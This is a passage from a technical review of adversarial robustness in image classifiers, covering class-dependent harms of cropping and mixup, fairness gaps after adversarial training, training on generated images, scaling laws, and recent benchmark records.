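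Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and barely changed clean accuracy, which was 87.27%. Hard images seem to contain information that improves clean accuracy but that a network cannot use robustly. Lee and colleagues also present theorems with this conclusion, but the experiments are more informative because the theorems assume that hard images have no robust features.

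Their remedy keeps the hard images but softens their labels. It trains the network to assign some probability to the other classes, rather than a probability of 1 to "cat", and to assign them more for harder images. In their tests, even softening the labels of the hardest images by a fixed amount improved robustness about as much as removing those images, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

### Which version of the claim survives

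Little evidence supports the claim that robustness and accuracy are incompatible in principle on standard image datasets at the usual perturbation limits. The proofs of a permanent conflict require an attacker who can make an input more typical of another class than of its own. The measured distances between classes and people's ability to recognise slightly altered photos suggest that the usual limits do not allow this. The last few points of accuracy on some benchmarks may still come from patterns that no robust classifier can use.

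The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on photos, current methods trained on a fixed set of images lose clean accuracy when they add robustness to ℓ∞ changes of the usual size. The loss grows with the perturbation limit, and training on additional images has reduced it but not removed it. It also depends on which alterations the developers chose, since training against rotations and shifts did not reduce clean accuracy in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment. The fourth premise therefore describes present methods accurately, but it does not establish that future methods must also lose accuracy.

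## Unequal costs across classes, subgroups and new data

A network's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on some classes falls. Developers usually choose training settings by the average, so they may not notice these losses. The losses fall under the fourth premise, that robustness reduces performance on other data, but they also occur with ordinary data augmentation, which isn't meant to defend against attacks.

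### Cropping and the barn spider

Random cropping is one of the most common augmentations for photos. Each time a photo comes up in training, the algorithm cuts out a piece covering a random share of its area and enlarges that piece. The label stays the same. The usual setting for ImageNet allows any share from 8% to 100%, so nearly a quarter of the pieces contain less than 30% of the photo.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, varied the lower limit on crop size and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each setting. As they lowered the limit from 100% (no cropping) to 8%, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% (on average, from 34 to 23 of the 50 test photos). Accuracy on "academic gown" fell steadily from 62% to 40%.

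They then tested, for each of the 1,000 classes, the hypothesis that cropping improves accuracy. For ResNet-50, they rejected it with 99% confidence for 2.6% of classes, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance if cropping made no difference to any class. The share was 0.7% for a small vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so the harm also depends on the architecture.

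One explanation is that a crop can remove the evidence for the label. Balestriero and colleagues tested six trained networks on smaller and smaller crops. On average, accuracy held up until a crop contained less than about 30% of the photo. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at about 50%. The effect of colour changes on accuracy also varied by class. Because the networks were already trained, the colour tests show which classes depend on colour, but not how training with colour changes would affect them.

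The same augmentation can therefore encode a true assumption about one class and a false one about another. If a crop no longer shows the labelled object, a network that fits every training example has to learn a wrong rule. False labels cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Balestriero and colleagues also found class-dependent effects with weight decay, which penalises large weights and does not rely on any assumption about images. For 15.3% of classes, they could reject, at the same confidence level, the hypothesis that weight decay helps ResNet-50.

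The losses can persist when a network is reused for another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and fitted a new linear classifier to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photos. Accuracy on one of these classes was 70% without cropping in the original training and 30% with it.

### Ambiguous labels and confused classes

Earlier studies reported that strong cropping lowers accuracy by as much as 20% on individual ImageNet classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) rescored the networks with newer labels that list every plausible answer for each photo, and found that the earlier figures overstate the problem. The original labels allow only one answer per photo, although many photos show several objects and some classes are nearly identical.

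Under the original labels, their networks' accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% with mild cropping to 47% with the usual setting, but under the new labels the usual setting gave the highest accuracy. For the 50 classes that cropping had harmed most, the average loss shrank from about five percentage points to one. The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points. These figures may still be slightly too high, because Kirichenko and colleagues measured each loss from the class's best result at any cropping strength, and that result may have been high by chance.

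To explain the remaining losses, they looked at which classes the networks confused, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. About 53% of the confusions were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between practically identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The other 10%, probably the most serious mistakes, were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

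Cropping causes such confusions by making one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". After training on enough of these crops, the network labels photos of wheels as cars, so accuracy falls for the class "wheel" even though the harmful training examples come from the class "car".

This would explain why the harmed classes still lost accuracy when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping their photos. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the classes that networks increasingly named by mistake, such as "car". For each of these classes, they chose the cropping strength that minimised the sum of two errors, which for "car" were other objects labelled as cars and cars labelled as something else. The table compares the methods on ResNet-50.

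| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting (at least 8% of the photo) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild cropping (at least 60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No cropping for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for 10 classes | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

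Leaving the harmed classes uncropped made the harm much worse, perhaps because close-ups of wheels then came almost entirely from photos of cars. Adjusting the cropping for 50 classes recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points that mild cropping for every class would have recovered, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. With a small vision transformer, adjusting ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.28% to 55.49%.

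These results are encouraging, but more than half of the loss remained, and the method requires first training networks at several cropping strengths to find which classes to adjust.

### Other augmentations and datasets

Mixup, another popular augmentation, blends two photos and their labels. In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2023), mixup raised a network's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.89% to 80.38%. Accuracy improved on 76 classes, including beetles (up 7.33 points), and fell on 24, including dolphins (down 6.67 points). Neither the kind of object nor the network's original accuracy on a class predicted which classes would lose accuracy.

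Leaving 40% of the training examples unmixed reduced the number of harmed classes to 18 and their average loss of accuracy from 2.22 to 1.52 points. It also raised overall accuracy to 80.71%, so in this case fairness between classes did not conflict with average accuracy.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment on smaller images. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when cropping shortened each side of the training images by 36%. Accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when cropping removed 10% of each side, and was close to zero at 43%. These drops are much larger than those on ImageNet, but the method was also harsher, because they cropped every training image by the same amount and the network never saw a whole coat until the test. A vision transformer was less affected,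 or responded differently, on the same datasets.

Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) argue in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* that training for average accuracy leaves some classes with lower accuracy even without augmentation, so augmentation may only worsen an existing problem. They give more weight to classes with low accuracy as training proceeds. Giving all the weight to the worst class did not work, because another class then became the worst and accuracy kept fluctuating. When they kept every class's weight above a minimum, accuracy became more even across classes on six datasets, with little effect on the average.

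### Cats and cars after adversarial training

Adversarial training produces larger accuracy gaps between classes than ordinary training does. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images. The table shows the two classes with the lowest accuracy and the two with the highest accuracy after ordinary training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

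| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points on cats and only 4.3 on cars, yet robustness rose almost four times as much on cars. The low clean accuracy on cats does not fully explain the low robustness on them. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, it still got 70% of cars right afterwards, but only 27% of cats. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a larger network, on images of house numbers, and with training against ℓ2 changes.

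This network's average robust accuracy of 43.6% would badly mislead anyone who needed the network to recognise cats. An attacker who can choose the target would pick the weakest class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving system that resists attacks on average but not on images of people.

Xu and colleagues describe the differences between classes after ordinary training as negligible, while Benz and colleagues consider them substantial and find that adversarial training widens them. The figures in the table fit Benz and colleagues' description better, since cats had more than six times the error rate of cars after ordinary training. Robust accuracy at that stage was equal across classes only because it was zero for all of them.

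### Why the harder classes lose more

Xu and colleagues explain the widening gap with two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions:

$$x\sim\begin{cases}\mathcal{N}(\theta,\ K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y=+1\\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\ \sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y=-1\end{cases}$$

The class averages are mirror images of each other, but K is greater than 1, so inputs of the positive class are more spread out and harder to classify. The best linear classifier adds up all the values of an input and compares the sum with a threshold. An attacker can push the two classes towards each other, and adversarial training selects the threshold that works best after that push. Xu and colleagues proved that this threshold is always closer to the hard class than the threshold from ordinary training is, so the clean error rate falls for the easy class and rises for the hard one.

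For example, suppose the rescaled sums average −3 with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy class, and +3 with a standard deviation of 2 for the hard class. The attacker can shift any sum by 1.

| Training | Threshold | Clean error, easy class | Clean error, hard class | Error under attack, easy class | Error under attack, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.78 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
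| Adversarial | −0.34 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

After the push, many inputs of the compact class lie just short of the threshold. Moving the threshold away from them prevents more errors than it causes in the other class. The average error under attack falls from 9.6% to 8.5%, and the average clean error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%. But the gap in clean error between the classes more than doubles, and the hard class becomes easier to attack.

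The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. On CIFAR-10, the cat class lost far more clean accuracy than the hard class does in the model, and it did gain some robustness. The model also doesn't explain what makes a class of photos hard.

Benz and colleagues attribute this mainly to similarity between classes. Their networks often confused cats with dogs, about equally in both directions. On CIFAR-100, most mistakes were between related classes, such as different kinds of people. The same classes tended to be strong or weak across many architectures, and changing the training algorithm's settings made little difference, which suggests that the pattern comes from the data. Benz and colleagues also used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild images with mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. Networks trained on either kind of image showed gaps between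 classes.

### Correcting the gap

The simplest correction gives weak classes more weight. After each pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the others. With adversarial training, this narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between the worst class and the average from about 30 points to about 10. Robust accuracy on cats rose by around seven points, but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, and average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%.

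Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by treating two kinds of error separately. An attack succeeds either because the network was already wrong about the unaltered image, or because the image was correctly classified but close to a decision boundary. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, checks both error rates for each class on images held back from training. It then applies one or both of these corrections:

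- Reweighting gives a class more weight in training when either error rate is too far above the average.
- A larger margin trains the class against stronger attacks, up to twice the usual limit, when too many of its images lie near a boundary.

The results below are for CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks limited to 8/255. The worst class is the one with the lowest accuracy on each measure.

| Method | Average clean accuracy | Worst-class clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
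|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| Older reweighting method | 80.8% | 71.7% | 41.8% | 19.9% |
| Fair Robust Learning, reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Fair Robust Learning, larger margin | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Fair Robust Learning, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Using both corrections raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 13.2 points and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On house numbers, average clean accuracy rose instead, from 90.6% to 92.3%. Large gaps between classes therefore result partly from training for the average. The gaps remain considerable, since an attacker could still fool the CIFAR-10 network on almost 70% of images in its weakest class after both corrections.

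Researchers have since proposed many more corrections. *GF-Score* (2026) lists some that adjust the strength of the training attack for each class and others that train for the worst-case mixture of classes. It also proposes a way to measure differences in robustness between classes in any trained network without attacking it.

The most vulnerable class can also change with the type of threat. Benz and colleagues tested a network on distorted CIFAR-10 images and found that cats were the weakest class under attack, while dogs were the weakest under most everyday distortions. With random noise, the network labelled many images of other classes as frogs, which made its accuracy on frogs look very high. A developer who fixes the gaps between classes under one kind of alteration may not fix them under another.

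### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on subgroups within a class, such as cows photographed on a beach. Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarially trained networks can rely more on backgrounds and other spurious cues than ordinary networks do. One possible reason is that adversarial training removes only patterns that a permitted change to the image can reverse, and a spurious cue may be harder to reverse than a genuine one.

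Suppose an animal's outline identifies it in 99% of training photos but shifts pixel values by only 0.02, while the background identifies it in 90% and shifts pixel values by 0.3. Ordinary training favours the outline because it is more accurate. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, can reverse the outline cue but hardly affect the background, so adversarial training favours the background. The network becomes more robust to small changes but worse at recognising animals in unusual settings, such as cows on beaches. This argument would not apply if the outline had the larger effect on pixel values.

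Ordinary augmentation can have a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues cite studies in which augmentation made networks rely more on spurious cues, and in which smaller crops made them rely more on texture. In their own example, cropping a photo labelled "academic gown" sometimes leaves only the mortarboard, and the network then tends to predict "academic gown" for photos that show only a hat.

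Robustness may also fail to carry over to new data. Serrano and colleagues found that deepfake detectors lost most of the protection gained from adversarial training when tested on faces from another dataset.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ImageNet network assigns one of its 1,000 classes to any input, even a handwritten digit. Developers can add a detector that uses the network's outputs or internal activations to flag such unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied how the network's training affects these detectors. They tested 21 detectors with 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

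The main measure is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing. Averaged over detectors and test sets, it was 88.9% for a network from the adversarial-training series with the attack limit set to zero, 80.3% for one trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and 70.6% for one trained against changes of 8/255. Clean accuracy also fell across the three networks, from 75.9% to 63.9% to 54.6%.

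Part of this decline could come from the extra mistakes that robust networks make on familiar images. The simplest detector treats an input as unfamiliar if the network's highest class probability is low, so it also flags familiar images that the network finds difficult to classify. It scored 90.7% when the familiar images were ones the network had classified correctly, but 67.7% when they were ones it had misclassified. But Krumpl and colleagues found the same overall relationship between accuracy and detection when they considered only correctly classified images, so these mistakes are not the full explanation.

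Among networks at least as accurate as the standard ResNet-50, higher accuracy was very weakly correlated with worse detection of unfamiliar images (−0.08). Strong augmentation such as Mixup compresses a network's internal features, which increases the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Some of the harm depends on which detector is paired with which network. This pairing explained 21% of the variation in results, more than the network or the detector did alone. Several detectors worked best with the standard network, which their developers had probably used for testing. GRAM, a detector based on statistics from many layers, lost only 1.7 points on average when the training method changed. A developer could avoid part of the loss by choosing a different detector.

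### Transfer to new tasks

Adversarial training can also help with new data. In 2020, Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks can transfer better to new tasks than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. Benz and colleagues cite another study that reached the same conclusion.

This is compatible with a greater reliance on backgrounds, because the two findings concern different uses of a network. In transfer learning, a developer takes the features a network has already learned and trains a new classifier on them with labelled examples from the new task. If grass doesn't help distinguish two breeds of cow, the new classifier learns to ignore it. A test of spurious cues uses the original classifier, which still treats grass as evidence of a cow. A network's features can therefore be useful for many tasks even if its original classifier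 combines them badly for unusual photos.

The patterns that adversarial training removes may also matter less in a new task. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features from networks trained with labels were of little use to other learning methods, which suggests that many of these features are specific to the original task. Losing them would lower accuracy more on ImageNet than on other tasks.

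Transfer can improve on average but get worse for some classes, as with the iNaturalist class that fell from 70% to 30%. Cropping caused that drop, so developers would need to check individual classes to find out whether adversarial training has the same effect.

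## What more data and larger models change

Most of the experiments described so far used small datasets and modest networks, so the limits they found might disappear as data and computing power grow. The proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy gives this explanation some theoretical support, and the history of results on CIFAR-10 also supports it. The table shows selected RobustBench entries for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

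| Year | Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photos (robust self-training) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Photos from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

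Clean and robust accuracy both rose over seven years. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 percentage points, but about 22 of those came in the first three years and only 8 in the next four, even though the later networks trained on far more images.

### Training on generated images

A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images, can start from pure noise and produce a new image in a series of small steps. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used such a model to enlarge CIFAR-10 without collecting any new photos:

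1. They trained an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model on the 50,000 training images.
2. They generated at least a million new images and had the ordinary classifier label them.
3. They adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

The procedure resembles robust self-training, with generated images in place of unlabelled photos. For the largest network, a million generated images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%, and 100 million images with longer training raised it to 66.10%. On images of house numbers, robust accuracy rose from 56.83% to 60.90%. On ImageNet it rose only from 44.44% to 45.30%, perhaps because that dataset already has more than a million photos.

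Standard augmentations such as mixup had failed to improve adversarial training in this way. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the images these methods produce are too close to the originals. When they compared images using the internal features of a trained network, 90% of mixup images had their closest match in the training set, compared with 29% of images from the diffusion model. Another 29% of the diffusion model's images were closest to an image in the test set.

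Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and changed little else. Robust accuracy rose to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and to 42.67% on CIFAR-100, where the previous best was 34.64%. They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the number of training steps fixed, so any improvement came from greater variety rather than longer training. The results below are for a smaller network under AutoAttack.

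| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point in training | Robust accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network lost nine points of robust accuracy on test images if training continued for too long. This loss, called robust overfitting, disappeared with 500,000 generated images. Using a hundred times as many added less than two points. Wang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the network's limited capacity. Longer training also helped when there was enough data. With 20 million images, six times as many passes raised the same network's robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

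A network from the same year with 71.07% robust accuracy also used 50 million generated images. Salvatore and colleagues measured its class regions and found that some were unusually small.

### How the generator's bias enters the classifier

A generator trained on 50,000 photos gets all its information about cats and trucks from those photos. It adds an inductive bias, which is a set of assumptions about how images vary between and around the training photos. The classifier then learns from images built on those assumptions, so part of the gain from "more data" comes from better assumptions.

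Even crude generated images help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of each CIFAR-10 class and drew extremely blurry images from it. When these made up 20% of the training mixture, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points. More sophisticated generators did better. The next table shows their results for a network that reached 54.44% robust accuracy without generated images. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower values are better. The third column shows how repetitive the generated images are, and an ideal generator would score about 33%.

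| Generator | FID | Images whose closest match is another generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution for each class | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (the diffusion model) | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model, but the classifier trained with its images was 2.6 points less robust. Its images were slightly more repetitive, and slightly more of them were closer to the training set or to one another than to the test set. A single quality score therefore doesn't measure everything about generated images that affects the classifier.

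Gowal and colleagues proved that a network with unlimited capacity can become as robust when trained on generated images as when trained on real ones, if three conditions hold. The classifier that labels the generated images must be right on every realistic image, the generator must never produce an image that is adversarial to that classifier, and the generator must have some chance of producing images close to every realistic one. For a network with limited capacity, the generated images must also occur in the same proportions as real ones.

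Label accuracy seems to matter less in practice than the proof suggests. Replacing a labelling classifier of 95.68% accuracy with one of 74.47% lowered robust accuracy only from 60.73% to 58.15%. Gaps in what the generator produces are harder to fix. If it rarely draws cats from behind, the classifier gets little robust training on such cats, and the resulting loss of robustness would barely lower the average over the whole test set.

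Wang and colleagues may have added another bias when they built their set of a million images. They generated five million, scored them with an ordinary network, and kept the top-scoring 20% in each class. This favours typical images over unusual ones, which may improve average results because adversarial training handles hard examples badly. For their larger sets they kept every image.

Diffusion models may improve robustness through their internal features as well as the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to align its internal features with a diffusion model's features, which the study describes as partly robust and diverse. This brings the diffusion model's inductive bias directly into the classifier. The study reports consistent improvements over adversarial training alone across several datasets.

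### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted formulas to the results. One of them, slightly rearranged, is

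$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

L is the loss on test images, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is the loss that would remain however large both became. Better generated images reduce it, but even perfect ones, with an FID of zero, would leave a loss of E.

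The fitted floor was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one. The formula accurately predicted results for two generators left out of the fitting. It worked poorly for the worst generator, so Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more flexible version, which gave similar floors.

The law helps in deciding how to divide computation between a larger network and more training images. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much computation calls for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many images. With poor images, more of the computation should go to the network. The 2023 record holder was too large for its training set. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% robust accuracy, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% using the same amount of computation.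 More computation then produced the 73.71% network.

Another network reached 71.7% without training on any original CIFAR-10 photos. It learned about the dataset only through the generator, so a good generator's bias lowers this average score only slightly.

Under the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images and a network of unlimited size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also about 90%, and that matching it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. Their record network needed a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so this estimate extrapolates the curve to almost a billion times more computation.

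The exact plateau is unreliable because it comes from a long extrapolation. The experiments covered one family of architectures and one small dataset, and a better training method could change the constants. But the formula gives good reason to doubt that scaling up present methods will be enough to solve even CIFAR-10.

### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Part of the floor may come from the test itself, because people also misclassify many of the attacked images. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions correctly about 64% of the time on average, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions.

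Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. The other 39% appeared to show a different class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse.

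Assuming people would recognise every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the predicted plateau, but it does not show that the two have the same cause. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team. They also misread roughly one in ten of the unaltered versions of the 727 images, so some images may have been unclear before the attack. The attacks targeted the network, so images designed to fool people might have lowered human accuracy further.

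Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. A gap of 17 points remains, so flawed test images explain only part of the network's failures.

The finding also matters for adversarial training, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. The assumption usually holds for attacks on fragile networks, which mostly add meaningless noise, but attacks on robust networks have to alter features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training create invalid images too, in which case the network would learn from false labels. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes do not rule this out, because an altered picture of a horse can look like a deer without matching any deer picture in the dataset.

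### Thirty-six models and six kinds of alteration

Training on far more real photos, without adversarial examples, is another way to test the objection. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet classes with six kinds of alteration:

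- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the photo, similar to those in some CAPTCHA puzzles
- semi-transparent patterns of coloured polygons
- objects cut out of their photos and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- common distortions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and embroidery

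The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong once they are altered. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged this rate over the six kinds of alteration, estimating it from differences in accuracy where they didn't have the matching original images. They found that a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower.

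These two figures overlap, because developers usually train larger models on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times more parameters was still 12.5 points. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by about 13 points on the first estimate and by only 2 on the second.

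Comparisons between closely related models suggest that the second estimate is too low. The average attack success rate against a version of the image-text model CLIP was 27.1% when it was trained on 400 million images and 24.3% when it was trained on 2.5 billion. For BEiTv2, another image model, the rate fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when its developers added a stage of training on a larger version of ImageNet. The extra training barely affected how often colour changes succeeded, but it cut the success rate of one polygon pattern from 77.9% to 49.9%. Another pattern worked as well as before.

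The effect of size is easier to see in DINOv2, a family of image models, because all four models in the table learned from the same 142 million unlabelled images.

| DINOv2 parameters | Colour changes | Circles | Polygons | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 4.9% | 60.2% | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| 87 million | 3.2% | 41.9% | 21.9% | 16.0% |
| 306 million | 2.0% | 21.2% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
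| 1.14 billion | 1.9% | 13.4% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models, which learn from images and captions, came close, but their dataset was about 155 times as large. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's advantage to careful selection of its training images. Their comparison of datasets is consistent with this. At equal size, models trained on images collected automatically from the web had attack success rates about seven percentage points higher than the others.

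However, the models differ in more than selection. DINOv2 uses a different training method from CLIP, and the CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet's labels. Training method alone had little consistent effect. Average success rates were 27.9% for models trained on image-text pairs, 28.4% for those trained without labels and 34.3% for those trained with labels, and the groups overlapped considerably.

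Selecting data can also create a weakness. One CLIP model learned from two billion images that an automatic filter had chosen for quality. Faint circles fooled it on 15.0% of photos, and fooled the CLIP model trained on 400 million images on 23.2%. The most opaque circles fooled the model trained on filtered data more often than the other model, on 87.7% of photos compared with 83.0%. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed photos of partly hidden objects. If so, the choice of training data determined which alterations the model could handle, just as the choice of perturbation set does in adversarial training.

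### New shapes and new colours

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested how far robustness to one kind of mask extends. They trained three versions of an ordinary ResNet-50 for three more passes through ImageNet, adding polygon patterns to half of the photos, with a different mixture of patterns and colours for each version.

All three retrained networks handled new shapes well. Five-sided polygons fooled the original network on 38.7% of photos and twenty-sided ones on 46.8%, but both shapes fooled each retrained network on less than 16%. The retrained networks also resisted rotated patterns, different numbers of polygons and masks twice as opaque as those in training.

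The models generalised less well to new colours than to new shapes. The version trained with one colour scheme did noticeably worse on two others. Adding the second scheme to training improved results on it, but all three versions still did poorly on a third. The version trained on random shapes in two colour schemes did best when both shape and colour were new. This fits the third premise fairly well, though nobody would have known beforehand that a new colour is less similar to the training data than a new shape.

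In a separate test with only ten classes, six people classified photos covered by a polygon pattern. At the highest opacity, the people were right 93.3% of the time and the original ResNet-50 was right 26.2% of the time. The version trained on a single pattern had these colours in its training data, but not this pattern. It reached 87.2%, slightly more than the 86.5% of a DINOv2 model with over three times as many parameters and more than a hundred times as much training data. For this one alteration, a few passes of targeted training worked about as well as a very large increase in scale, but DINOv2's robustness did not depend on anyone choosing polygons in advance.

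All of these tests used fixed or random alterations, not worst-case pixel attacks that use a particular model's gradients to exploit it. A low success rate for masks, like one for random noise, is therefore weak evidence of robustness to worst-case attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks to check whether the trends they found hold.

### Current records and web-scale training

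As of April 2026, the 73.71% network from 2024 still had the highest confirmed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the RobustBench ranking. One entry, which added a step to the record network to suppress small variations in its internal features, had scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. A stronger attack then reduced its score to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's. RobustBench invites stronger attacks because developers may adapt their defences to the standard test.

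The CIFAR-100 record was even older. In April 2026, the highest score in RobustBench was still the 42.66% achieved by the network that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Among ranked ImageNet networks, the highest AutoAttack score in mid-2024 was 59.64%. The same feature-suppressing step had raised it from 59.56%, but that gain is too small to count as progress until the network has been tested against stronger attacks.

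Adversarial training has lagged behind ordinary training in scale partly because it requires more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each update with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary update. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this computational burden as the main obstacle to using much larger models and datasets. It nevertheless describes as promising the CIFAR-10 results with 50 million extra images and the success of larger networks on ImageNet.

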